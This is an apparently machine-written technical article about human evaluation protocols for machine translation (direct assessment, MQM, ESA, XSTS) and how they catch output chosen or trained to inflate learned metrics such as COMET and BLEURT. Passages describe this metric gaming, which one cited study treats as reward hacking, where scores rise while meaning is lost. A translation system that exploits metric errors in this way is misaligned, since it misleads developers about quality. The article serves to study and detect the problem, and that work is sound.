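# Human evaluation protocols for detecting translations and summaries that game learned quality metrics

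## Learned quality scores and the ways people check them

Developers of machine translation systems need to know whether each change has improved the output, but human judges are too slow and expensive to consult every time. For routine work, they use automatic metrics, which give each translation a numerical score. Older metrics such as BLEU count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference, a human translation of the same text. Developers have largely switched to learned metrics such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, which are models trained on human quality ratings to score new text.

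Learned metrics agree with human judgement much better than word counting does, so developers also use them to build systems. A system can produce many translations and keep the one with the highest score, or its developers can train it to raise the score directly. Either method almost guarantees a higher score. But the metric only estimates what people would think, so text can also score well because of the metric's errors. Metric-gamed output is text chosen or trained in this way whose score overstates its quality as people judge it. A difficult case is a translation that reads smoothly but has lost part of the source's meaning, and automatic summaries carry the same risk. People have to read the output to find such problems, and evaluation protocols differ considerably in which ones they can detect.

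### How a metric learns from ratings

COMET starts as a multilingual language model, a network that has learned general patterns of many languages from raw text. Developers add a final layer that outputs a single number. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes each training example as a source text, a system's translation, a reference translation and a person's score. Training adjusts the model until its number is close to the person's. A quality estimation (QE) metric is trained the same way but without the reference, so it can score a translation of any text.

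Most of the ratings come from WMT, the yearly machine translation conference, whose organisers hire people to judge the competing systems. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) describes two versions of COMET, one trained on overall scores that people gave between 2017 and 2019, and the other trained on overall scores up to 2021 and then on error marks by professional translators. A newer metric, *Remedy* (2025), is trained on human preferences between translations.

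If raters tended to overlook some kind of error, a metric trained on their ratings will tend to give high scores to text that contains it. The metric also has to extrapolate to kinds of text missing from the ratings, sometimes with odd results. Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET empty lines in place of English–German translations and got an average score of 0.335 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.837 for a real system. Fluent German sentences unrelated to the source averaged 0.373, which fell to 0.244 when the researchers shuffled the words. Neither version conveys any of the source's meaning, so the difference of 0.13 reflects fluency alone.

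A simple filter can catch empty lines. It is much harder to write one for a missing "almost".

### From measuring to choosing

The usual baseline is greedy decoding, in which the translation model produces one translation by taking its most probable next token (a word or part of a word) at each step. Greedy decoding doesn't use the metric, but there are three common ways to add it.

In QE decoding, the system samples many candidate translations, scores each with a QE metric and keeps the highest-scoring one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also samples candidates, but its metric needs a reference. A new text has no human reference, so the system scores each candidate against all the others as if they were references and keeps the one with the best average score. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) uses 128 samples per source text.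 MBR decoding is slower because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples.

Reinforcement learning uses the metric's score as a reward during training, which makes high-scoring translations more probable. The metric therefore influences the trained model's output even when the model produces a single translation by greedy decoding.

A toy example shows what can go wrong. Take the German sentence *Der Stadtrat hat den Plan fast einstimmig angenommen*, which means that the city council adopted the plan almost unanimously. Suppose a system offers three candidates, with invented scores from 0 to 100:

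| Candidate | Translation | Careful human score | Metric score | Metric's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal (greedy) | The city council has accepted the plan almost unanimously. | 90 | 84 | −6 |
| Smooth | The city council unanimously approved the plan. | 60 | 88 | +28 |
| Free | All but a few councillors voted the plan through. | 80 | 58 | −22 |

The metric's errors average zero across the three candidates, but QE decoding picks the smooth version, whose score is the most inflated. Compared with greedy decoding, the metric's score is 4 points higher, while the careful reader's score is 30 points lower.

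These numbers are unsurprising. Each metric score can be written as true quality plus an error, so choosing the highest score favours both high quality and large positive errors. Even if the errors are random, average zero and are unrelated to quality, the chosen candidate's error will be above zero on average, and a larger set of candidates makes a large error more likely. Real metrics also have systematic errors. If a metric regularly gives too much credit to polished sentences with a qualifier missing, selection favours such sentences across the whole test set, and averaging over thousands of sentences does not cancel the error.

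MBR decoding selects the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others, so it protects only against differences that the metric registers. In two of the three versions, literal and free, the vote is not quite unanimous. Suppose the metric hardly reacts to "almost" and rates the similarity of literal and smooth at 94, smooth and free at 66, and literal and free at 60. Leaving out comparisons of a candidate with itself, the averages are 77 for literal, 80 for smooth and 63 for free, so smooth is selected again. If the metric took off 30 points whenever two versions disagreed about unanimity, the averages would be 62, 50 and 48, and literal would be selected.

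These techniques are common. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven of 36 participating teams said they used MBR decoding, and nine mentioned quality estimation separately. Some teams also used GEMBA-ESA as a reward. GEMBA-ESA is a set of instructions for getting a general-purpose language model to judge translations. It is not a learned metric in the strict sense, but a system can exploit its mistakes in the same way.

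Kovacs and colleagues used human ratings to test whether selecting translations with one metric and evaluating them with another avoids the problem. They found that other neural metrics also overestimated the selected translations, which is not very surprising given how much training data these metrics share. They call the problem metric bias and treat it as a case of reward hacking, the reinforcement learning term for a reward that rises without the behaviour people wanted.

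### What people judge

Human evaluation of translation has long distinguished adequacy from fluency. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes adequacy as preservation of the original meaning and fluency as the grammaticality of the translated text. Distortions, omissions and additions reduce adequacy, which many annotation schemes call accuracy. Fluency also includes how natural the text sounds, and an annotator can judge it without looking at the source. In the example, the smooth candidate is more fluent but less adequate than the literal one.

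A summary has to leave things out, so an omission is not an error in itself. Coverage is how much of the source's important content the summary includes, and it can be poor even when every sentence in the summary is true.

The earliest WMT campaigns, from 2006, had annotators rate adequacy and fluency separately on five-point scales. The organisers later switched to ranking outputs against each other, then in 2017 to a single score that emphasised adequacy. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, attribute the last change partly to a finding that fluency and adequacy ratings were highly correlated. Using a single score was reasonable when bad translations tended to be bad in both respects, but metric-gamed output may be bad in only one.

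### Four protocols from the annotator's side

In **direct assessment (DA)**, the annotator reads a source segment (the unit to be scored, from one sentence to a paragraph or more) and its translation, then scores the translation on a slider from 0 to 100. Some campaigns show a human reference instead of the source. Since 2022, WMT has put more descriptive labels on the scale. In the similar wording Kocmi and colleagues used for their own protocol, 0 means that no meaning is preserved, 33 that some is, 66 that most is, with few grammar mistakes, and 100 that meaning and grammar are perfect. DA is quick and needs little training, but it produces only a single number and doesn't record the annotator's reasons.

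**Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).** Here the annotator gives no overall score. In the version that Freitag and colleagues set out, a professional translator reads the segment within its document and highlights each error, up to the five most severe. Every highlight gets a category, such as Accuracy/Omission or Fluency/Grammar, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or sits in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but loses no meaning. "Neutral" is for matters of taste. A formula then turns the marks into penalty points:

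MQM score = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

Neutral marks carry no penalty. If a segment is too garbled to pick out individual errors, the annotator marks all of it as a non-translation, which carries a penalty of 25 points. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, and five major errors also total 25, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. Without the five-error limit, scores have no maximum. A segment's final score is the average across its annotators. Some studies write the penalties as negative numbers.

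Freitag and colleagues chose the 5 in the formula empirically. The MQM standard recommended 10, but they tried weights from 1 to 10 on resampled data and found that 5 best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell systems apart. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), an early test of MBR decoding with learned metrics, uses the same weights. Kocmi and colleagues provide some independent support for them. Their annotators both marked errors and gave an overall score, and a ratio of 4.8 to 1 best reproduced the overall scores.

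Those annotators were following the **Error Span Annotation (ESA)** protocol. In ESA, annotators highlight errors as minor or major, without assigning categories, and then set a slider from 0 to 100. They mark omissions with a special "missing" tag next to the translation, since a gap has no words to highlight. The slider value is the official score, and the marks are there to make annotators look for errors before choosing it.

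In **pairwise preference**, the annotator sees two outputs for the same source and says which is better. That choice alone doesn't show how much better the output is or why.

The next example compares the smooth candidate with the literal one under all four protocols, again using invented numbers. In this example, every annotator finds the literal version slightly stiff, worth one minor style error.

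| Protocol | Annotator notices the missing "almost" | Annotator overlooks it |
|---|---|---|
| DA | Smooth 60, literal 90 | Smooth 95, literal 90 |
| MQM (lower is better) | Smooth 5, literal 1 | Smooth 0, literal 1 |
| ESA | Smooth: major mark on "missing", then 60; literal: minor mark, then 90 | Smooth: no mark, then 95; literal: minor mark, then 90 |
| Pairwise preference | Literal is better | Smooth is better |

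When the annotator overlooks the error, all four protocols confirm the metric's score, because no formula can account for an error that nobody saw. A protocol can make annotators more likely to notice the error by requiring them to search for errors or by showing them a version with "almost" next to one without it.

The protocols also differ in how they score an error once an annotator notices it. An MQM annotator who thinks the size of the majority is unimportant might call the omission minor. Both versions then score 1, and the loss becomes a tie. WMT25 aimed for segments of around 100 words, and in a paragraph that long, one missing "almost" might change an overall score by only a few points. MQM deducts 5 points for the same omission if it is marked major, because its formula does not adjust for segment length. Kocmi and colleagues consider this a defect, since longer texts get larger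 penalties for the same density of errors, but it is useful for detecting a single small error.

MQM also lets researchers add up the accuracy errors alone, because every marked error has a category. With a DA score of 60, they can't tell whether the translation lost points for accuracy errors or for bad grammar.

### Measuring agreement

Because a text has no single correct translation, researchers often judge an evaluation by how closely its annotators agree. They measure agreement in several ways, which can lead to conflicting conclusions.

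Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely they follow a straight line. Kendall's uses only order, comparing how often two judges rank pairs of translations the same way with how often they rank them oppositely. For both, 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no correlation. A constant difference in strictness affects neither coefficient, so if one annotator gives 90, 80 and 70 and another gives 70, 60 and 50, the correlation is still 1. For whole systems, researchers often report pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that two evaluations put in the same order.

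Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between two scores, which in that example is 20 points. It has the opposite weakness, because scores that sit near the average can have a modest error and still be useless for ranking. Zouhar and colleagues ran COMET on English–German translations at very low numerical precision and compared the results with human scores. The mean absolute error rose only from 10.4 to 10.8 points, but Kendall's correlation fell from 0.274 to 0.109 and pairwise accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.385, which is worse than chance.

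Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when annotators give identical scores and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It is lower when some annotators are stricter than others. By convention, values below 0.667 are too low even for tentative conclusions. For the ESA scores of WMT25, alpha between human annotators was below this threshold in nearly all language pairs and domains. The researchers doubt that the threshold is realistic for such a subjective task.

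Agreement between two annotators on where the errors are is usually measured with F1, which combines the share of one annotator's marks that the other also made with the same share in reverse. A lenient version counts two marks as a match if they share one character. Even with this version, Almaghout and colleagues found an F1 of only 0.51 between human annotators on MQM data from WMT 2023. On the ESA data from WMT25, it was 0.45 overall and 0.20 for the "missing" tag, so annotators using ESA seldom agreed on omissions like the lost "almost". Agreement on omissions was higher in the MQM data, with an F1 of 0.36 when both annotators had to choose that category. This was about the same as for mistranslations (0.37) and twice the figure for grammar errors (0.18).

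Some studies report overlap in one direction at a time, and the result can depend heavily on which direction they choose. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had professional translators re-annotate English–Russian output from WMT 2024. The new marks covered 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, but WMT's marks covered only 21% of the new ones. A reader who saw only the 90% would think that the two groups had marked much the same errors. The calculation also counts a segment as fully covered when the other group left no marks there to cover, so sparse marking raises the figure.

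High agreement, then, is weak evidence that annotators found the errors. Two people who both overlook the missing "almost" and give the translation 95 agree perfectly. Agreement can also come from obvious failures. At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues recorded a Pearson correlation between annotators of 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic, the highest of any language pair, and 0.23 for English to Chinese. Almaghout and colleagues examined the Arabic annotations and estimated that 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety. The annotators had correctly scored these zero.

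Two annotators' scores can correlate strongly overall even when the annotators disagree about the real translations. Suppose both give 0 to six out of ten translations. One gives the other four 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the second gives them 90, 100, 70 and 80. The correlation is 0.96 over all ten but −0.6 over the four real translations. Researchers studying subtle losses of meaning would need the second figure.

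Low agreement is ambiguous too, because two careful annotators may each find real errors that the other missed. Researchers can check annotators more directly by planting errors in known places. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of a translation with random words, which shows whether annotators are paying attention, but random words are a far less subtle error than a lost qualifier. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) instead planted false error marks to see whether annotators would remove them. This tests their willingness to overrule a mark, but not which errors they would find unaided.

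### What counts as detection

A human evaluation detects metric gaming when human scores stay flat or fall while the metric rises. The cleanest comparison is between the selected output and the same system's greedy output for the same sources, because only the selection differs. In the toy example, the metric rises by 4 points and the careful human score falls by 30, so the evaluation detects the gaming. If an annotator overlooks the error, the human score rises by 5 and the gaming goes undetected.

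A loss in human ratings is stronger evidence of gaming than the absence of a gain, because an evaluation with few segments or erratic annotators will find no reliable difference between almost any two systems, even when one is a real improvement. The absence of a gain is therefore informative only if the evaluation could have detected a gain of the size implied by the metric. This concern applies especially to ratings by crowd workers, which fared badly in a later re-evaluation of WMT 2020.

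An overall human score can also hide a loss of meaning when another quality improves. In the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues, selection with one metric gave about the same total MQM penalty as greedy decoding but a higher accuracy penalty. A lower human score may also be a false alarm, if annotators marked down a correct translation, like the free candidate above, only because its wording was unexpected. Error marks help with both problems because other people can check them against the source.

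## Crowd ratings against professional error marking: the WMT 2020 re-evaluation

In 2020, WMT ranked translation systems by direct assessment, using scores from crowd workers for translations into English. Researchers also judged metrics by how well they matched these scores. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-evaluate some of the 2020 output and got a very different ranking. This matters for metric gaming because a human evaluation can't expose a metric's mistakes if its raters are less reliable than the metric.

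### Why WMT adopted direct assessment

WMT adopted direct assessment in response to poor annotator agreement. In the early 2010s, its annotators ranked several outputs from best to worst. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which corrects for chance and uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Between 2011 and 2014, kappa ranged from 0.26 to 0.40 for different annotators, and only from 0.41 to 0.58 when the same person judged the same items twice.

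Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, proposed a slider instead. They had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers use it to rate fluency. The slider alone did not improve agreement between workers. With scores sorted into five categories, kappa was 0.12, against 0.16 for an ordinary five-point scale. But the slider let the researchers clean up the scores statistically.

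The researchers hid exact repeats and deliberately damaged copies of translations in each batch of 100 sentences. A reliable worker should give a repeat about the same score as before and a damaged copy a clearly lower one. Only 13% of workers passed a statistical test of this, and none of those judging German did. The researchers also standardised each worker's scores by subtracting that worker's average and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes strict and lenient workers comparable. Removing the workers who failed and standardising the remaining scores raised kappa for a simple split into good and bad translations from 0.33 to 0.48. However, standardising without removing anyone gave 0.51, so the researchers advised caution in interpreting agreement figures for standardised scores.

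A follow-up by Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, extended the method to adequacy. Workers compared each translation with a human reference, so they did not need to know the source language. They earned US$0.90 for 100 judgements, which made it affordable to average many scores. Averaging removes much of the noise because workers who click at random favour no system. The researchers repeated WMT's 2012 evaluation of Spanish–English translation in both directions for about $40 per system. They confirmed the original rankings and, with a similar number of judgements, found more statistically significant differences between systems.

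This suited systems that made many obvious errors. But averaging doesn't cancel an oversight that most workers share, such as missing a lost qualifier.

The filter does not solve this problem either. To make a translation noticeably less adequate, the researchers had to delete four words from a sentence of 9 to 15 words, and five from one of 16 to 20. The literal translation in the earlier example, "The city council has accepted the plan almost unanimously", has nine words, so it would lose four. A worker who notices four missing words is paying attention, but might still miss the loss of "almost".

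WMT made direct assessment its official method in 2017. By 2020, the best systems made far fewer obvious errors.

### The second look at WMT 2020

Freitag and colleagues used 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English segments of news text from WMT 2020. They evaluated ten translations of each test set, including three human translations into German and two into English. Linguists produced one of the German translations, Human-P, by rewording an existing translation as much as possible, with synonyms and different sentence structures. The machine systems included all those at the top of WMT's own ranking.

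The researchers compared WMT's scores with three new sets of judgements:

| Evaluation | Annotators | Scale | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT direct assessment | English–German: 115 researchers and translators; Chinese–English: 219 crowd workers | 0–100 | 0.47; 0.86 |
| Crowd scalar rating | 276 crowd workers; 70 crowd workers | 0–6 | 3; 1 |
| Professional scalar rating | 6 professional translators per language pair | 0–6 | 3 |
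| MQM | 6 other professional translators per language pair | Error marks | 3 |

WMT's figures are below one because it scored only some of each system's documents and discarded ratings from unreliable raters. All four groups saw the segments within their documents. WMT's Chinese–English workers compared the output with a human reference, while everyone else compared it with the source. Each professional judged all ten versions of their assigned documents, so a strict annotator would mark down every system, not just some.

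The next table shows where each evaluation ranked the human translations and how many pairs of systems it put in the same order as MQM, counted from the published rankings. Guessing would match MQM on about half of the pairs.

| Evaluation | Human ranks, English–German | Human ranks, Chinese–English | Pairs ordered as in MQM, English–German | Pairs ordered as in MQM, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
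| WMT direct assessment | 1, 4, 10 | 9 (of 9) | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd scalar rating | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 7 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professional scalar rating | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, one tie |
| MQM | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | | |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The gap was large under MQM, where the English–German human translations averaged 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 penalty points and the best machine system averaged 2.02. For Chinese–English, the human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine system 5.03.

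By this count, WMT's Chinese–English ranking agreed with MQM no better than guessing would. Eight of its 18 disagreements with MQM involve one human translation, which the crowd workers ranked last. They did not rate the other human translation because it was their reference. The low ranking may be partly due to the use of a reference, since raters can penalise a correct translation for being worded differently from it.

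Freitag and colleagues also compared the automatic metrics submitted to WMT 2020 with the MQM rankings. Almost all of them matched MQM better than WMT's human scores did, so those scores would have been a poor check on the metrics. But for English–German, MQM annotators clearly preferred the human translations to the machine output, and the metrics largely did not. The metrics' average Kendall correlation with MQM was 0.64 across machine systems and fell to 0.12 when the human translations were included.

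### Separating the annotator from the protocol

Crowd workers and professionals rated the same segments on the same scale, so their scalar ratings show the effect of the annotator most clearly. For English–German, the crowd's averages ranged from 4.85 to 5.31 and the professionals' from 3.32 to 5.16, a spread four times as wide. The professionals scored the best human translation 0.15 points lower than the crowd did, but they scored every machine system more than one point lower. They therefore saw problems in the machine output that the crowd had missed or excused, and were not simply stricter with every translation.

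Rater expertise affected the system ranking less in English–German, where the crowd agreed with MQM on 41 of 45 system pairs. It seems to have mattered a lot in Chinese–English, although the crowd there gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three. The crowd and the professionals cost about the same.

The professionals' scalar ratings and MQM produced nearly identical rankings, so for ranking whole systems, the choice of annotator made more difference than error marking. Freitag and colleagues considered professional scalar ratings sufficient for a campaign like WMT, and MQM cost three times as much.

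On individual segments the two protocols differed more, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.5. MQM annotators also agreed better with each other, with average pairwise agreement of 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, compared with 0.30 and 0.17 for the scalar ratings. To make these figures comparable, the researchers sorted MQM scores into seven bins, matching the seven points of the scale. One bin covers scores above 0 and up to 5. If one annotator marks a missing "almost" as minor and another as major, their scores of 1 and 5 fall in the same bin and count as agreement. So do two scores of 1 for different errors. The figures therefore suggest that MQM annotators agreed better on roughly how bad a segment was, but they don't show that the annotators found the same errors.

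Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM becomes necessary when two systems are close in quality. They cite two Chinese–English systems that are only 0.04 points apart on the professionals' scalar rating but, according to their results table, 0.29 points apart under MQM. The two scales differ, however, and as a share of the range between the best and worst machine systems, the gap is only slightly larger under MQM (35%) than on the scalar rating (29%). The researchers also report that MQM produced twice as many statistically significant differences between systems as WMT's ratings, but the annotators, the protocol and the number of ratings all differ in that comparison. MQM is plausibly more sensitive, but this experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

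WMT's English–German raters were researchers and translators, so crowd workers can't be the reason for its poor ranking either. These raters agreed with MQM less often than the crowd workers who used the 0–6 scale did. Too few ratings may be a better explanation. WMT had about 670 usable English–German ratings per system, and different systems had ratings for different documents. By resampling their own data, Freitag and colleagues estimated that even MQM needs 951 ratings per system to reach an expected Kendall correlation of 0.9 with the full English–German ranking, and 3,720 for Chinese–English. Those estimates assume that every system is rated on the same sentences, taken three at a time from many documents. With the same number of ratings, sampling three sentences at a time gave more accurate rankings than rating longer stretches of fewer documents.

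The free paraphrase, Human-P, is relevant to false alarms. WMT ranked it last, the crowd fifth and both groups of professionals third. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to check, and suggest that requiring raters to mark specific errors keeps them from underrating free ones. Expertise alone seems to explain most of its higher ranking among professionals, since those who didn't mark errors also placed it third. The paraphrase did have flaws, and its MQM penalty was nearly twice that of the best human translation.

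### Which errors produced the gap

Most of the MQM penalty came from accuracy errors. In the English–German data, they were 42% of all marks but 62% of the machine systems' penalty points, and in Chinese–English they were 52% of marks and 70% of points. Mistranslation was by far the largest category in both. Fluency errors were common, but annotators rarely considered them serious. In English–German, they rated 2% of fluency errors as major, compared with 24% of accuracy errors. Ranking the systems on accuracy errors alone gave almost the same order as the full score.

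Systems that ranked well on fluency did not always rank as well on accuracy. One English–German system, eTranslation, had the lowest fluency penalty of the seven machine systems but only the fourth-lowest accuracy penalty. Researchers looking for metric-gamed output would want to see this sort of profile.

Small omissions are a harder case. Annotators marked 61% of omissions as major in Chinese–English but only 13% in English–German, so an omission in a German translation usually added one penalty point, no more than an awkward phrase did. Both the texts and the annotators may contribute to this difference. Professionals following the same instructions varied in strictness, with average penalties ranging from 3.50 to 6.27 points per segment in Chinese–English.

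An omission mark does not always indicate a bad translation. In Chinese–English, human translations had a higher omission penalty than the machine systems (0.65 points per segment against 0.51), and in both language pairs they had a higher penalty for additions. The researchers suggest that translators sometimes give up a little literal accuracy for a more natural text. The number of omissions is therefore weak evidence of a loss caused by metric gaming unless it is compared with a baseline from the same system's ordinary output.

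### A direct score for meaning alone

A scale that covers both meaning and grammar, like the 0–6 one, makes raters combine the two, and they may let smooth wording make up for an error. An alternative to error marking is to keep the single score but tell raters to ignore fluency. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, did this with a five-point scale called XSTS. Annotators see the source and the translation, without being told which is which, and judge how closely their meanings match:

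- 1: the sentences share very little, and may be about different topics.
- 2: they share some details, but important information differs or is missing.
- 3: they are mostly equivalent, and only unimportant details differ.
- 4: they are paraphrases, with differences only in things like style or emphasis.
- 5: they are completely equivalent in meaning and expression.

The instructions include a disfluent sentence that still earns a 5. "The city council unanimously approved the plan" omits "almost" and should get a 3 or a 2, depending on how important the annotator thinks the omission is. Its fluency should not raise the score.

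Licht and colleagues tested XSTS on 250 sentences from public Facebook posts, translated between English and six other languages in both directions. Their annotators were professional translators with at least three years' experience. Kappa averaged 0.55 for XSTS and 0.43 for direct assessment, which the same kind of professionals did on a five-point scale rather than the 0–100 slider that WMT's raters used. The XSTS scale had four points because the top two were merged, which removes a difficult distinction, although the researchers say that a later study with five points confirmed the result. Direct assessment had higher agreement in five of the twelve directions, and kappa for XSTS ranged from 0.12 (Indonesian to English) to 0.99 (English to Indonesian).

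The same experiment shows that annotators can agree closely even when their scores have little power to detect differences. When annotators used the meaning scale to compare a translation into English with an English reference, average kappa was 0.54, the highest of any method for that direction. But these scores barely separated human translations from the better machine system, while direct assessment and XSTS with the source both separated them.

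XSTS also comes with a calibration set of 1,000 pairs of English sentences, which annotators for every language score alongside their normal work. If the agreed average for the set is 3.0 and an annotator's average is 3.2, the researchers subtract 0.2 from all of that annotator's other scores. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project to build translation systems for many languages, used XSTS and a calibration set to compare quality between language pairs. The correction does little to help detect metric gaming, which involves comparing two outputs in the same language pair. If the same annotators score both, subtracting 0.2 from all of one annotator's scores leaves the difference unchanged.

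XSTS only partly addresses the objection about fluency. Its instructions make clear that smooth wording can't compensate for a loss of meaning. This differs more from the 0–6 scale, whose level descriptions mention grammar, than from WMT's direct assessment, which already focused on adequacy. But XSTS does not require annotators to search for errors, so they may still overlook a loss of meaning. Licht and colleagues also did not test whether fluent wording influenced the scores, for instance by giving annotators a smooth and a clumsy version with the same error.

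### What WMT did next

WMT's metrics task, which tests automatic metrics against human judgement, began collecting its own MQM annotations in 2021. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) call direct assessment unreliable for high-quality translations. They hired eleven professional translators for English–German and Chinese–English, and assigned one annotator to each segment instead of three.

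One of the re-evaluation's reasons for preferring MQM was that it ranks human translations above machine output. This test is somewhat circular, because it assumes that the human translations are better. In the 2022 evaluation, one of the two English–German human translations came third, with 0.91 penalty points against 0.79 for a machine system. The organisers wrote that such a result usually means something has gone wrong with the evaluation. They went back to the error annotations, which slider scores would not have provided, and confirmed that the human translation did contain errors.

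The main translation task kept direct scoring for longer, then switched in 2024 to professional annotators using ESA, a cheaper successor to MQM. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 error marks on 48 systems in WMT's 2026 data. Because ESA has no error categories, researchers can't count the accuracy errors without reading the marked passages.

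## Early tests of metric-optimised decoding, 2021–2022

Researchers also used professional error marking to check whether translations chosen by a metric were better. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, by Markus Freitag and three co-authors, tested MBR decoding this way. Annotators found fewer errors in translations chosen with BLEURT than in the system's ordinary output. But other experiments from the same period showed that choosing translations by metric could also make them worse, and that COMET scores fell only slightly when numbers or names were wrong.

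### A human gain with a lower BLEU score

The ordinary output came from beam search. Like greedy decoding, beam search looks for a highly probable translation, but it keeps several partial translations at each step (four in this study) instead of one. The most probable translation isn't always a good one. For the German phrase *mit Ansage*, describing an outbreak that people could see coming, beam search produced "with announcement", whereas two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue".

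Freitag's team sampled 1,000 candidates per sentence from a translation model with 375 million parameters. They ran MBR decoding with each of five metrics: BLEU, chrF (which counts shared character sequences), YiSi (which compares words by their representations in a language model) and two versions of BLEURT. Only BLEURT was trained on human ratings. Nine professional translators, four for English–German and five for German–English, then marked errors using the MQM categories and weights from the re-evaluation.

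For English–German, beam search averaged 2.03 penalty points per segment. Choosing translations with the two versions of BLEURT reduced this to 1.57 and 1.66, both statistically significant improvements, while choosing with YiSi raised it to 2.45. For German–English, beam search averaged 0.35, and BLEURT reduced this to 0.30 and 0.27, which was not a significant change.

The English–German translations improved in meaning as well as style. With the newer BLEURT, major errors of terminology unsuited to the context fell from 151 to 98, awkward style from 66 to 46, mistranslations from 70 to 58 and omissions from 18 to 7.

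The translations selected using BLEURT were better than those from beam search, but not nearly as good as their scores implied. The newer version of BLEURT gave the translations it had selected an average score of 79.0, compared with 75.6 for a human translation of the same text. Yet the human translation had an MQM penalty of 0.39, less than a quarter of the penalty for the selected translations.

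### Why disagreement between metrics settles nothing

BLEURT and the human judgements improved, but BLEU fell from 34.3 to 25.4. A developer who trusted BLEU would have rejected the change. The selected translations used different words and sentence structures from the reference, which BLEU penalises even when they are correct. The human translation scored 31.5 BLEU, which was also lower than beam search.

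The same study contains three cases where the learned metric disagreed with BLEU and was wrong. In smaller follow-up experiments on English–German, three professional translators rated output on the 0–6 scale. The table shows changes relative to beam search with the same translation model. The selection metrics use different scales, so only the direction of their changes is comparable.

| Selection method | Model size (parameters) | BLEU | Selection metric | Human score |
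|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 375 million | −8.9 | +7.4 | +0.20 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 93 million | −10.4 | +0.8 | −0.76 |
| QE decoding with COMET-QE, 2020 version | 375 million | −14.2 | +24.6 | −0.42 |
| QE decoding with COMET-QE, 2021 version | 375 million | −19.1 | +1.9 | −1.03 |

In every row, the selection metric rose and BLEU fell, but the translators saw an improvement only in the first row. The size of the fall in BLEU is also an unreliable guide to their ratings, which improved with a fall of 8.9 but clearly worsened with a fall of 10.4.

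The smaller model probably failed because its candidates were worse, and MBR decoding needs good candidates. QE decoding sometimes chose sentences unrelated to the source, and it has no safeguard when the metric overrates one. In MBR decoding, such a sentence usually scores poorly because it differs from the other candidates.

### COMET's favourite was not always the best

Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared beam search with four methods that use metrics. The first was QE decoding with COMET-QE, and the second was MBR decoding with COMET. The third, tuned reranking, combined four QE metrics with the translation model's own probability, using weights chosen to raise COMET scores on separate data. The fourth used tuned reranking to make a shortlist for MBR decoding. The researchers tested all four on large models translating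 news and small models translating talks.

Professional translators hired through the freelancing site Upwork, all native speakers of the target language, rated 300 sentences of at most 30 words for each language pair. They saw the different versions of a sentence side by side, in random order, and scored each from 1 to 5. The scale resembles XSTS, except that a 4 and a 5 differ only in how natural the sentence sounds. The translators earned $18–20 an hour and finished about 50 sentences an hour, so 300 would take one person about six hours.

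The table gives the average human rating, with the COMET score in brackets.

| Method | English–German news | English–Russian news | English–German talks | English–French talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 (0.58) | 3.62 (0.54) | 3.68 (0.30) | 3.92 (0.48) |
| QE decoding | 4.19 (0.60) | 3.25 (0.62) | 3.67 (0.41) | 3.63 (0.56) |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 (0.63) | 3.65 (0.64) | 3.90 (0.47) | 4.05 (0.64) |
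| MBR decoding | 4.27 (0.64) | 3.66 (0.62) | 3.79 (0.45) | 4.05 (0.61) |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 4.30 (0.64) | 3.72 (0.67) | 3.83 (0.50) | 4.09 (0.66) |

QE decoding raised COMET scores in all four tests, but human ratings fell in three and barely moved in the fourth. BLEURT scores also rose in all four, although BLEURT was not used to select the translations, so checking with a second learned metric would not have exposed the problem. The two-stage method had the highest COMET score in every test, but translators ranked it first in only two. For the small models, all three methods other than QE decoding improved human ratings by a statistically significant amount. For the large models, the only significant improvement came from the two-stage method in English–Russian.

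Professional translators and linguists from Unbabel, a translation company, then marked errors in the news translations under a version of MQM. Their annotations confirmed the damage from QE decoding, which increased major errors in English–German from 139 to 204. They also showed a clearer benefit from tuned reranking in English–Russian than the ratings had. Reranking gained only 0.03 points on the 1–5 scale, which was not significant, but it reduced major and critical errors from 288 to 186 and significantly improved the MQM score.

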